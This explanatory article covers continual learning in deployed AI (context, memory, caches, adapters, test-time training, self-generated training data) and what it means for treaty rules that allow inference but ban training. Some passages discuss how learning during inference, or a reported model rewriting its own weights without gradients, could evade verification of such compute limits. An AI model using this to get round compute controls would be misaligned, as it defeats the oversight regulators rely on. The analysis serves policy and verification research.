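# Continual learning in deployed AI systems and inference-only compute rules

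## What are training, inference and continual learning?

Training is the process of making an AI model, and inference is running one that already exists. For most commercial AI so far, the developer has finished training a model before selling access to it. Several proposals for limiting dangerous AI rely on this division. They would allow inference on existing models but forbid or cap the training of new ones. In continual learning, an AI system keeps improving from a stream of experience without losing earlier abilities. A system that learns while people use it makes training and inference harder to separate, and how much harder depends on what changes inside the system.

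Suppose a software company starts using a coding assistant in January, and by July its programmers undo fewer of the assistant's edits. Several things could explain this. The assistant may keep a file of notes on the company's code and reread it at the start of each session. The supplier may have added a small component and trained it on that code. Or the supplier may have replaced the whole model, perhaps many times. The programmers would see much the same improvement in each case, but only the second and third involve training.

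Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its assistant by replacing the whole model, called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from sessions with the current version and turns users' reactions into scores. It uses the scores to adjust every number in the model, then tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so six months at full pace would produce more than 800 versions. In the company's own comparison, for Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

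### Weights, passes and gradients

A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, arranged in large matrices, that determine how the model responds to text. For example, Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 70.4 billion weights spread over 80 layers, according to *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers.

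To run the model, a computer turns each input token into a list of 8,192 numbers and multiplies that list by the matrices of each layer in turn. This calculation, called a forward pass, produces a probability for each of about 128,000 tokens that could come next. To write an answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference in the ordinary sense consists only of forward passes, which do not change the weights.

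Training adds three steps. After the forward pass, the computer compares the model's prediction with a target, such as the token that really came next, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and finds, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The full set of these sensitivities is the gradient. Finally, a procedure called the optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

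new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. Most large training runs use a more elaborate optimiser, Adam or a variant of it, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the optimiser state. A system that only answers questions has no use for them. JAX's *The Training Cookbook*, a guide to a widely used programming library, treats the weights and the optimiser state as the minimum that a training program must keep.

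Training therefore needs much more memory. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, advises in *Transformer Math 101* (2023) that inference seldom needs more than 20% extra. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that training adds about 560 gigabytes of optimiser state and some 21 terabytes of intermediate results, which the backward pass reuses. The latter figure assumes that the model learns from four million tokens at once. For 1,000 tokens, the same formula gives about five gigabytes. Even a small update to all the weights thus needs several times the memory of inference, mainly because of the optimiser state.

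Commercial developers usually do training and inference at separate times. They train a model on a very large body of text, train it further to follow instructions, freeze its weights, test it and then put it into service. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer, points out that a user who praises a chatbot's answer changes nothing in its weights. If the chatbot later seems to remember the user, it is looking up stored text. Cursor calls its own frequent updates unusual and notes that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

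Freezing the weights also has a practical benefit. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that AI now "relies on static weights to build trust", because people expect a model that worked yesterday to work today. A test result describes one set of weights, and as long as those weights don't change, the tester at least knows which model the result describes.

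### What training and inference cost

Computing costs follow from the passes by simple counting. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass has two such jobs to do at every matrix. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives them from the chain rule of calculus: the computer must find how the loss depends on the matrix's weights, in order to update them, and how it depends on the matrix's inputs, in order to carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each job costs as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per weight per token. With P for the number of weights and D for the number of tokens, the standard estimates are

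training ≈ 6 × P × D operations, and inference ≈ 2 × P × D operations.

The training estimate fits published figures well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the family's largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula gives the same number for that model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

For a model with 70 billion weights, the estimates come out as follows.

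| Work | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Processing 1,000 tokens | 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| One learning step on the same 1,000 tokens | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10³ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

A learning step takes only about three times as much computation as reading the same text, but the full training run equals 15 billion such steps. How To Scale Your Model estimates that the run would occupy 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips for about 44 days. A single step is about one second of arithmetic for one such chip at peak speed, although the weights alone would need the memory of two.

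Total inference compute also grows with use. By the same formulas, a service that processes 45 trillion tokens with this model uses as much compute as the original training run. Jackson and colleagues describe trillions of tokens passing through Cursor's service, so a popular product could reach that volume. Total compute is therefore not enough to tell whether an operator is training a model, because inference alone can use a lot of compute and a model that learns a little at a time may use little.

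The factor of three is approximate. Trainers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. EleutherAI puts the extra compute at no more than one forward pass, which would raise the factor to four. With very long texts, relating each token to all the others takes more compute than everything else. How To Scale Your Model places this crossover at about 64,000 tokens for a model of this width. Beyond that, both estimates are much too low, though the ratio between them barely changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, P should count only the weights in use.

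### Learning without forgetting

Although a learning step takes little compute, developers do not let their models learn from every conversation, partly because of catastrophic forgetting. A network stores what it has learned across shared weights, so an update that improves it on new material also disturbs what it knew before. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the result as a rapid loss of performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones in sequence. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it remains a problem in large language models.

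The surest remedy is to retrain on all the data, old and new, but this is slow and expensive, and sometimes impossible because nobody kept the old data. The German manufacturer Bosch has this problem with models that predict when its machines will need maintenance. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines data from 25 product configurations that Bosch introduced over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration while the old ones stayed in production, and the machines generated too much sensor data to keep. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to alternatives such as plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the new data alone. However, these models perform one narrow task, and a general-purpose assistant has far more abilities that it could lose.

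Methods for reducing forgetting fall into three families. Replay mixes samples of old training data into the new. Regularisation limits how much the weights that matter most for earlier tasks can change. Its best-known example is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017. The third family adds capacity to the network for each new task, leaving the old weights largely unchanged. Goodhart thinks the latest research has not solved forgetting, though it may reduce the interference between new learning and old.

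People also use the term "continual learning" in two senses. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* defines it narrowly as updating a model's weights from its use, and considers the argument that this may be unnecessary. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model that could hold six months of work in its context might become useful too, without any change to its weights. In the broader sense, continual learning is any lasting improvement from experience, wherever the system stores it. The broader sense suits a discussion of regulation better, because a regulator worried about what a system can do has reason to care about improvement through context as well as through weights.

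### Where a system can keep what it learns

There are five main places.

- The current context is the text that the model is reading now, including instructions, examples and the conversation so far. It can change the model's behaviour considerably, but the effect ends when the text is gone. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a former Google flagship, could hold about two million tokens.
- External memory consists of notes, documents or records outside the model. The system searches them and puts the relevant parts back into the context in later sessions. People can usually read these records.
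- A stored key-value cache holds the intermediate results that the model computed for a text, so that it need not process the text again. For Llama 3 70B, How To Scale Your Model puts the cache at about 160 kilobytes per token, or 5.3 gigabytes for a text of some 32,000 tokens.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains on top of a frozen model, often for one customer or one task. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Transformer compares the memory that one adapter needs to that of a short phone video.
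- The full weights can absorb new learning directly, as in Composer's case, and every user of the new version then receives it.

Size is a poor guide to whether stored data is a cache or a lasting change to a model. If a model built like Llama 3 70B could read two million tokens at once, its cache would take up about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as its weights, while an adapter that permanently changes its behaviour might fit on a phone.

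Training usually means computation that changes a model's weights in order to improve its behaviour. This includes changes to adapters or full weights, but not to the context, external memory or caches. Nearly all training uses gradients, so a backward pass is normally a reliable sign of it, but a recent experiment suggests that training could happen without one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and blocked all gradients and optimisers. The model wrote short programs that altered the weights, and tested the results with forward passes. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems that it had not seen. Fan, He and colleagues say that this involved "no training", but it was training under the definition above, since the weights changed and the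 behaviour improved. The result is still narrow. The task was to reduce one kind of failure, answers that ran out of space or ended in repetition, and the model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions with a final check. Smaller models of the same family made no edit or damaged themselves.

### The idea of an inference-only rule

An inference-only rule lets specified computers run approved models but not train models. Its advocates want to stop AI from becoming more dangerous without taking away the services people already use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction part of a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban new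 training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the total for the 70-billion-weight model above, and inspectors would first establish whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because they want to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once one did, governments would also have to control its use, and the group expects such controls to be more invasive. An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), suggests a physical check in which the connections between groups of chips are fast enough to carry text but too slow to carry gradients. The treaty paper acknowledges that an innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to the agreement and its verification, and might arrive with little warning.

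## How can a model learn in use while its weights stay fixed?

An operator who may run a model but not train it can still make it better at its job, because a deployed assistant consists of more than weights. Around the model runs a program, often called the harness, which assembles the text that the model reads, carries out its commands and keeps files between sessions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, writes the state of such a system as a pair (θ, s), where θ stands for the weights and s for everything kept outside them. With frozen weights, learning from experience means

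(θ, s) → (θ, s′).

The retained state s can take several forms, and they differ in who can read or delete them and in how long they last.

### Text in the context

In-context learning is the simplest kind of learning and needs no saved files. Suppose a prompt contains three customer complaints, each followed by the name of the department that handled it, and then a fourth complaint. A language model will usually name a sensible department for the fourth, although nobody trained it on this company's organisation chart.

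A model can learn from the text in front of it through a step called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, gives each earlier token a weight according to how well they match, and adds up the values in those proportions. The result feeds into the weight matrices that follow, which are the same for every user and differ only in the inputs they receive. When the model reads a complaint about a late parcel, it can therefore draw on an earlier complaint of the same kind and the answer beside it.

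While the model learns this way, the system holds the text and its key-value cache. Users can read and delete what they typed, but often not the instructions that the developer placed before it. The learning is lost when the session ends, which the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. If a conversation outgrows the context before the session ends, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex replace the older part with a summary, a process engineers call compaction.

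### Notes and memory features

An agent can carry a lesson into the next session by writing a note that the harness saves and reloads. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early agent of this type. It attempted tasks in a virtual world called ScienceWorld and revised a text memory as it went. On repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 percentage points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned by reflecting on its mistakes. The memory also raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

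The main assistants now have similar features, all of which work by adding text to the context. According to the *Overhang* essay, memory has become standard in Claude and ChatGPT, which summarise a user's conversations into a profile and insert it at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents also load a file of standing instructions, typically named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* described Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as following predefined workflows for memory and skills that leave the agent some freedom to choose what to keep.

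Anyone with access to a project folder can read, edit or delete a notes file in it. A profile sits on the provider's servers, so users depend on the provider's controls. Both last until someone removes them, and a newer model can still read them after it replaces the one that wrote them.

### Retrieval

Notes eventually outgrow the context too. Retrieval deals with this by loading only the records that seem relevant. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a typical design:

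1. After each task, the system saves a summary of the problem, the solution and the reasoning, along with whether the attempt succeeded.
2. A separate model converts the summary into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
3. When a new task arrives, the system converts its description in the same way and finds the nearest stored vectors.
4. It puts the matching summaries at the front of the prompt, up to a limit on length.

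The operator can read these records and delete them individually, and they last until deleted. However, a record influences the model only when the search finds it. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), a system answered 68.3% of the test questions correctly with simple retrieval and 93.3% with ideal retrieval, which always supplied the right records. Most of the errors with simple retrieval therefore came from finding the wrong text rather than misreading the right text. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that external memory does not escape the central problem of continual learning, because old and new experiences compete for limited room in the context instead of for the same weights.

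### Libraries of saved skills

A skill is a reusable procedure, whereas notes and records mostly describe facts and past events. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) defines skills as structured documents that set out when to apply them, which steps to follow and what knowledge the steps require. The agent usually sees only a short listing of the skills and opens one when a task needs it. Skills last as long as their files do, and people can read, copy and delete them as easily as notes.

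An operator can also test a procedure before saving it. Cheng, Du and colleagues did this over 12 rounds of code repair in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026). Their system saved a proposed skill only if it passed execution tests, and filed it under the task family it came from. Average performance was 0.816 when the agent drew only on skills from the matching family, compared with 0.713 when it drew on all of them. In 27 further comparisons with the tasks in random order, the sorted library beat a shared one by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared library did slightly worse than no learning.

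Agents do not always reuse the programs they save. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed an agent as it played games whose rules it had to discover. The agent's entire memory was a folder of scripts and notes. Across 689 level changes, it wrote 4,786 scripts. It typically carried forward the rule it had worked out and discarded the script that had established it. The researchers could count this directly because the memory was readable.

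### Caches prepared in advance

With each of these methods, the model must reprocess the saved text in every session unless the operator also keeps the key-value cache. Reloading the cache gives the same answers as rereading the text.

An operator can also optimise a cache by treating its keys and values as adjustable numbers and changing them by gradient steps until a much smaller cache gives nearly the same answers as the full document. Cartridges (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) works this way. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) groups it with compaction methods, which researchers judge by how well they preserve the model's behaviour with fewer resources. Optimising a cache requires backward passes but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

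A cache is harder to inspect than text memory because it consists of numbers that people cannot read. Only whoever runs the model can load or delete it. It also becomes useless when the model changes, because different weights would produce different keys and values.

### Imitating reinforcement learning with text

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a gradient step makes answers like the successful ones more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, keeps the attempts and the scores but edits a list of lessons instead of changing the weights. For each problem, the model makes five attempts with the current list in its context. If some succeed and others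 fail, the model summarises them and writes a short lesson about what made the difference. It then adds the lesson to the list, rewrites or deletes an existing one, or leaves the list alone.

The team ran this on 100 mathematics problems three times, for a total of 1,500 attempts, at a cost of about $18. The model was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights and could run code while solving problems. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its average score rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 problems. Each year has 30 problems, so the gains are roughly one problem for 2024 and one and a half for 2025. The practice seems to have caused these gains, since the model's scores fell slightly when it wrote the same number of lessons without attempting any problems.

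In the paper's tests, the method also outperforms smaller models with 32 billion weights that other groups had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, but the large model was already ahead of them before it learned anything. Comparing models of equal size is more informative, and changing the weights works better in that comparison, according to the paper's own results.

| Model with 32 billion weights | Method | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Learning cost |
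|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Editing a list of lessons | 29.1% | 33.5% | about $4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning on the weights (ReTool) | 29.6% | 67.0% | about $10,000 |

The two models are not identical, and the weight-based method typically needs thousands of examples, but it gained more than eight times as much from nearly the same starting point. Editing text was about 2,500 times cheaper. How well editing text works also depends on how well the model can use the lessons. On a web search test, DeepSeek's model improved from 63.2% to 67.8%, but the weaker QwQ-32B fell from 27.5% to 25.5% on a subset of the questions.

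### Measuring what memory adds

A strong model may do well from the start, so a high score does not show that it has learned anything. Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench to separate learning from initial ability. It covers six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Each task is a series of related problems with a hidden structure that the system can only discover by working through them. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names and prices in cents for some products and dollars for others. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned no longer holds.

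The researchers run each system twice, with and without access to its earlier experience, and calculate

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The results below are averages over the six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals where Asawa and colleagues give them.

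| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full conversation in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
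| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for notepads and the playbook, but with the same model, Mem0 did as well as the full conversation. The series are only tens of problems long, which favours keeping everything, while months of work would not fit in the model's context. The models date from the first four months of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

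How much memory helps also depends on how similar the tasks are. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) reports that agents with memory solved 47 to 49 of 50 new tasks of the same kind as those they had learned from, compared with 39 for an agent without memory. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared a controlled series, in which later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with ordinary series, in which such overlap was not guaranteed. Across coding, research and reasoning tasks, memory designs performed clearly differently in the controlled series but hardly differed in the ordinary ones. Gains there were often small, and in some cases memory made the agent worse.

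The most recent of these tests, *Continual Learning Exam*, is harder. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each with five successive assignments that build on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer's assistant lists the fixes that an old chip design needs, then diagnoses a fault, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and finally writes warnings for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Systems received feedback and could revise each failed submission once, which added 5.3 percentage points for the median system. These figures measure learning less well than the gain in Continual Learning Bench does. An agent that fails an assignment cannot attempt the later ones, so a low score could reflect either poor memory or an inability to do the work.

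### Does reading amount to a weight update?

Some researchers argue that the line between reading and training is less sharp than it looks, because a model that reads a context behaves exactly as if its weights had changed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a general proof. Take the matrix W that comes directly after attention. Without the context, its input would be some vector a. The context adds a vector d, so the input becomes a + d. Now define

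D = W d aᵀ / |a|²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row and |a|² is its squared length. Multiplying D by a gives W d, because aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels. It follows that

W(a + d) = (W + D)a.

The layer therefore gives the same output with the context as it would without the context but with slightly different weights. D is the smallest change to W that achieves this, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

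As a two-dimensional example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), let the input without context be a = (2, 1), and let the context add d = (1, 2). With the context, the input is (3, 3) and the output is (9, 12). The equivalent change in the weights is D = (W d)aᵀ/|a|². Since W d = (5, 5) and |a|² = 5, both rows of D are (2, 1), so W + D has the rows (3, 3) and (5, 2). Multiplying W + D by the original input (2, 1) also gives (9, 12).

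Dherin and colleagues extend the proof to complete transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For these, the equivalent change also includes a vector for each layer. In their test on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on simple regression problems, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

An earlier paper by von Oswald and colleagues, from 2022, makes the stronger claim that in a simplified transformer with suitable weights, reading a list of examples has the same effect as one step of gradient descent on them. Dherin and colleagues reproduce this result but treat it only as proof that a transformer could work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi questioned whether real language models do in a 2024 position paper. Dherin and colleagues found that the implied updates pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning, though again in a small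 model on regression problems. They also concede that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss, so being able to write the updates this way is weak evidence that the model learns by gradient descent.

A more basic objection is that D is specific to one query. In the example, suppose a different query produces the input (1, −2) and the context again adds (1, 2). The correct output is W(2, 0) = (2, 6). But D has no effect on this input, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the altered weights give (−3, 1), the same answer as without any context. The second query needs its own D, with both rows equal to (1, −2). Adding the two changes together gives the correct output for both queries, but not for a third query with the input (3, −1), where the combined weights give (11, 18) instead of (6, 13). In a real model, d also changes with the query. A language model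 would therefore need a new D for every token it generates.

The computer also never calculates D. It runs an ordinary forward pass with the original W, and no trace of D remains once the context is gone. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they call the updates implicit. The equivalence correctly describes how context affects a model, but the operator still has the same weights afterward.

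The calculation could, however, become a way to produce weight changes. Dherin and colleagues calculated the separate updates for up to 100 queries and fitted a single matrix to them. In a one-layer transformer, this matrix nearly reproduced the effect of the context, even on queries outside the fitted set. So far the method has worked only on a toy problem. An operator who saved such a matrix into a model would be changing its weights, much as an adapter does.

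### Can context and notes replace weight updates?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks that a model cannot learn everything it needs from notes alone. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a queue of students who have never played the saxophone. The first has one session with the instrument and writes down what she learned. The next reads her notes, tries to play and adds his own, and so on. Patel argues that however long the queue, no text could enable the next student to play well at the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain. He expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work, and doubts that these systems can do whole jobs as well as people if they carry only a text file from one session to the next.

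The opposing case is that a language model has already learned to program, write and reason from an enormous amount of text, and in a new workplace it mainly lacks local knowledge, such as where to find current prices and which customers need special treatment. Notes convey such knowledge well. The *Overhang* essay argues that contexts of more than a million tokens, good retrieval and more capable models might be enough in practice even if people learn differently, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Methods for managing context are also improving. *Context Language Models* (2026) tests one of them on runs of up to a full day. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the method scored 73.7% on a set of coding tasks, compared with 67.0% for Codex-style summarising, and used slightly less computation.

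On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel also objects that a cache growing with every user and every month of work becomes too large, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. He also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told him that a model may perform worse when deployed on longer texts than it was trained on. The *Overhang* essay expresses some of the same doubts and suggests that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones.

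The evidence so far suggests that how well a model can learn with fixed weights depends on what it has to learn. Notes and context are effective for facts about a particular codebase or database, which is most of what Continual Learning Bench tests. The figures for the two 32-billion-weight models suggest that they are much less effective for a general skill such as competition mathematics. Patel's point about scale also has some support, because keeping the full conversation was among the best methods in Continual Learning Bench but cannot continue indefinitely. Notepads and playbooks take up less room but mostly lost part of the benefit. Asawa and colleagues have not yet tested any system that updates its weights, so their results don't show whether such a system would do better on the same work.

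## How can a model's weights change while it is in service?

Notes and context work well for local facts, but a system may need weight changes to learn a new skill. Engineers can make these changes while the system is in service in four main ways.

| Method | Weights that change | The change lasts until | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | A small part of the model, as it reads | The text ends, in the usual design | One session |
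| Customer adapter | Extra weights beside a frozen model | Someone removes the adapter | One customer |
| Training on self-written data | An adapter or part of the model | Someone restores the old weights | Users of that copy |
| Pooled updates | All the weights | The next version replaces it | Every user |

### Test-time training

An ordinary transformer keeps the keys and values of every token it has processed, so each new token takes more computation than the one before. Test-time training instead stores the text in the network's weights, using gradient steps to update a small set of fast weights as the model processes the text while the remaining slow weights stay fixed.

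Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the same exercise as ordinary pretraining. The model predicts each next token of the user's text and updates the fast weights W after every batch of b tokens:

W_i = W_(i−1) − η × (average of ∇ℓ_t(W_(i−1)) over the tokens t in batch i).

Here ℓ_t is the loss on token t, ∇ℓ_t is its gradient and η is the learning rate. With batches of about 1,000 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. Ordinary attention covers the most recent 8,000 tokens, including those the fast weights have not yet been updated on.

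The system goes back to the initial weights W₀ for the next text. This reset is a design choice, and an operator could make the learning last by leaving it out. Tandon and colleagues mention earlier work in which a robot that learned from its own video stream improved much more when the researchers left out the reset.

The initial weights, W₀, need to be trained for these updates. During development, an outer training loop treats each training text as if a user had supplied it, runs the inner updates, and adjusts W₀ so that the model predicts well afterward. In a small demonstration without attention layers, the updates helped only slightly in a model that lacked this training, while a model that had it performed almost as well as one with full attention.

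The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the model with test-time training predicted slightly better than one with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times faster. However, it was worse at recalling details. It found a passkey hidden in a text of that length in 6% of cases, compared with 99% for full attention. Compressing a text into weights discards whatever looks irrelevant at the time. To protect older knowledge, the design pairs each changing layer with a second layer that stays fixed.

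A developer can also add the technique to an existing model. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, ByteDance and Peking University, 2026) updates the last matrix in each feed-forward block, which most language models already have. For every token, it adds η v zᵀ to the matrix, where η is the step size, z is the matrix's input and v is a target built from the tokens that follow. For example, suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), with z = (2, 1), v = (1, 0) and η = 0.1. The updated rows are (1.2, 2.1) and (3, 1). The output for z moves in the direction of v, from (4, 7) to (4.5, 7), while the output for (1, −2), which is orthogonal to z, stays at (−3, 1).

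This change has the same form as the implicit update D that Dherin and colleagues derived for in-context learning, but here the computer actually calculates and stores it. Calculating it needs no backward pass through the network, because the gradient of the chosen loss is this product. After further training, the method improved Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens. Researchers are still modifying the method. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) takes its target from the model's internal representation of the next position, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates selective, depending on the query.

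Google's version puts the changing weights in a separate memory network, M. In the design of Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, M learns to return a token's value when it receives the token's key. Its update has two lines:

S_t = m_t S_(t−1) − r_t ∇ℓ(M_(t−1)), and M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t.

The first line adds the new gradient, scaled by the learning rate r_t, to a share m_t of the previous step, so text that follows a surprising passage also affects the memory. In the second line, α_t controls forgetting, from 0, which keeps everything in memory, to 1, which erases it all. The network sets α_t from the text, so it can clear its memory in the middle of a document. With 760 million weights, the best Titans variants averaged 52.5% on common-sense tests, versus 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. Without the forgetting term, the memory network's accuracy on long texts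 dropped from 92.7% to 85.6%.

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) independently rebuilt the Titans design at small scale because Google had not released its code. They found that the memory network helped, but when they froze everything else and let only the memory learn from new articles, performance barely moved over 50 passes through the data and then slowly declined. They suspect that the frozen layers could not use what the memory had learned. Their model was far smaller than a commercial one, so the result is weak evidence of how a large Titans model would behave.

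Under the definition of training given earlier, all these methods count as training, even if the result lasts only minutes. A rule that followed the definition literally would also cover DeltaNet, a type of layer that engineers regard as ordinary inference. Tandon and colleagues point out that a common form of test-time training becomes identical to DeltaNet when the memory is a single matrix. A successor, Gated DeltaNet, has already run at large scale in the model Kimi Linear.

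### An adapter for each customer

An adapter keeps what it has learned between sessions. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is an n × m matrix, then B is n × r and A is r × m. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64. Training changes only A and B. Since B starts at zero, the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

In one layer of Llama 3 70B, each rank-16 adapter for an n × m weight matrix needs 16 × (n + m) weights.

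| Matrices in the layer | Size of each | Original weights | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 134.2 million | 524,288 |
| Key and value | 8,192 × 1,024 | 16.8 million | 294,912 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 8,192 × 28,672 | 704.6 million | 1,769,472 |
| Total | | 855.6 million | 2,588,672 |

The adapter is 0.3% of the layer's size. Over all 80 layers it has about 207 million weights and takes up 414 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Its optimiser state needs under 2 gigabytes, compared with 560 gigabytes for training the full model. Computation falls much less, from six operations per weight per token to about four in each learning step, because the backward pass doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen matrices but must still pass gradients through them.

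Adapters reduce forgetting but do not prevent it. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught new facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights and retested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA. An operator can undo the forgetting caused by LoRA by switching the adapter off, because the original weights are unchanged.

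Customers of Google's Vertex AI platform can already adapt Gemini models with LoRA, Transformer reports. A provider can keep one copy of the large model in memory and load a different adapter for each customer. According to Transformer, adapters are suitable for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

### Training on data that the model writes

A customer's documents are often poor training material. A single passage states each fact once, in one form of words, and a model that trains on it may learn to repeat the passage without being able to answer questions about it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT addressed this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), with a system called SEAL. It works in four steps:

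1. The model reads a new passage and writes its own training text, typically a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. The system trains an adapter on this text.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score becomes a reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of training text that earned high rewards.

The last two steps require questions with known answers, so they take place during development. Once the model has learned to write good training text, an operator can update it on new documents using only the first two steps.

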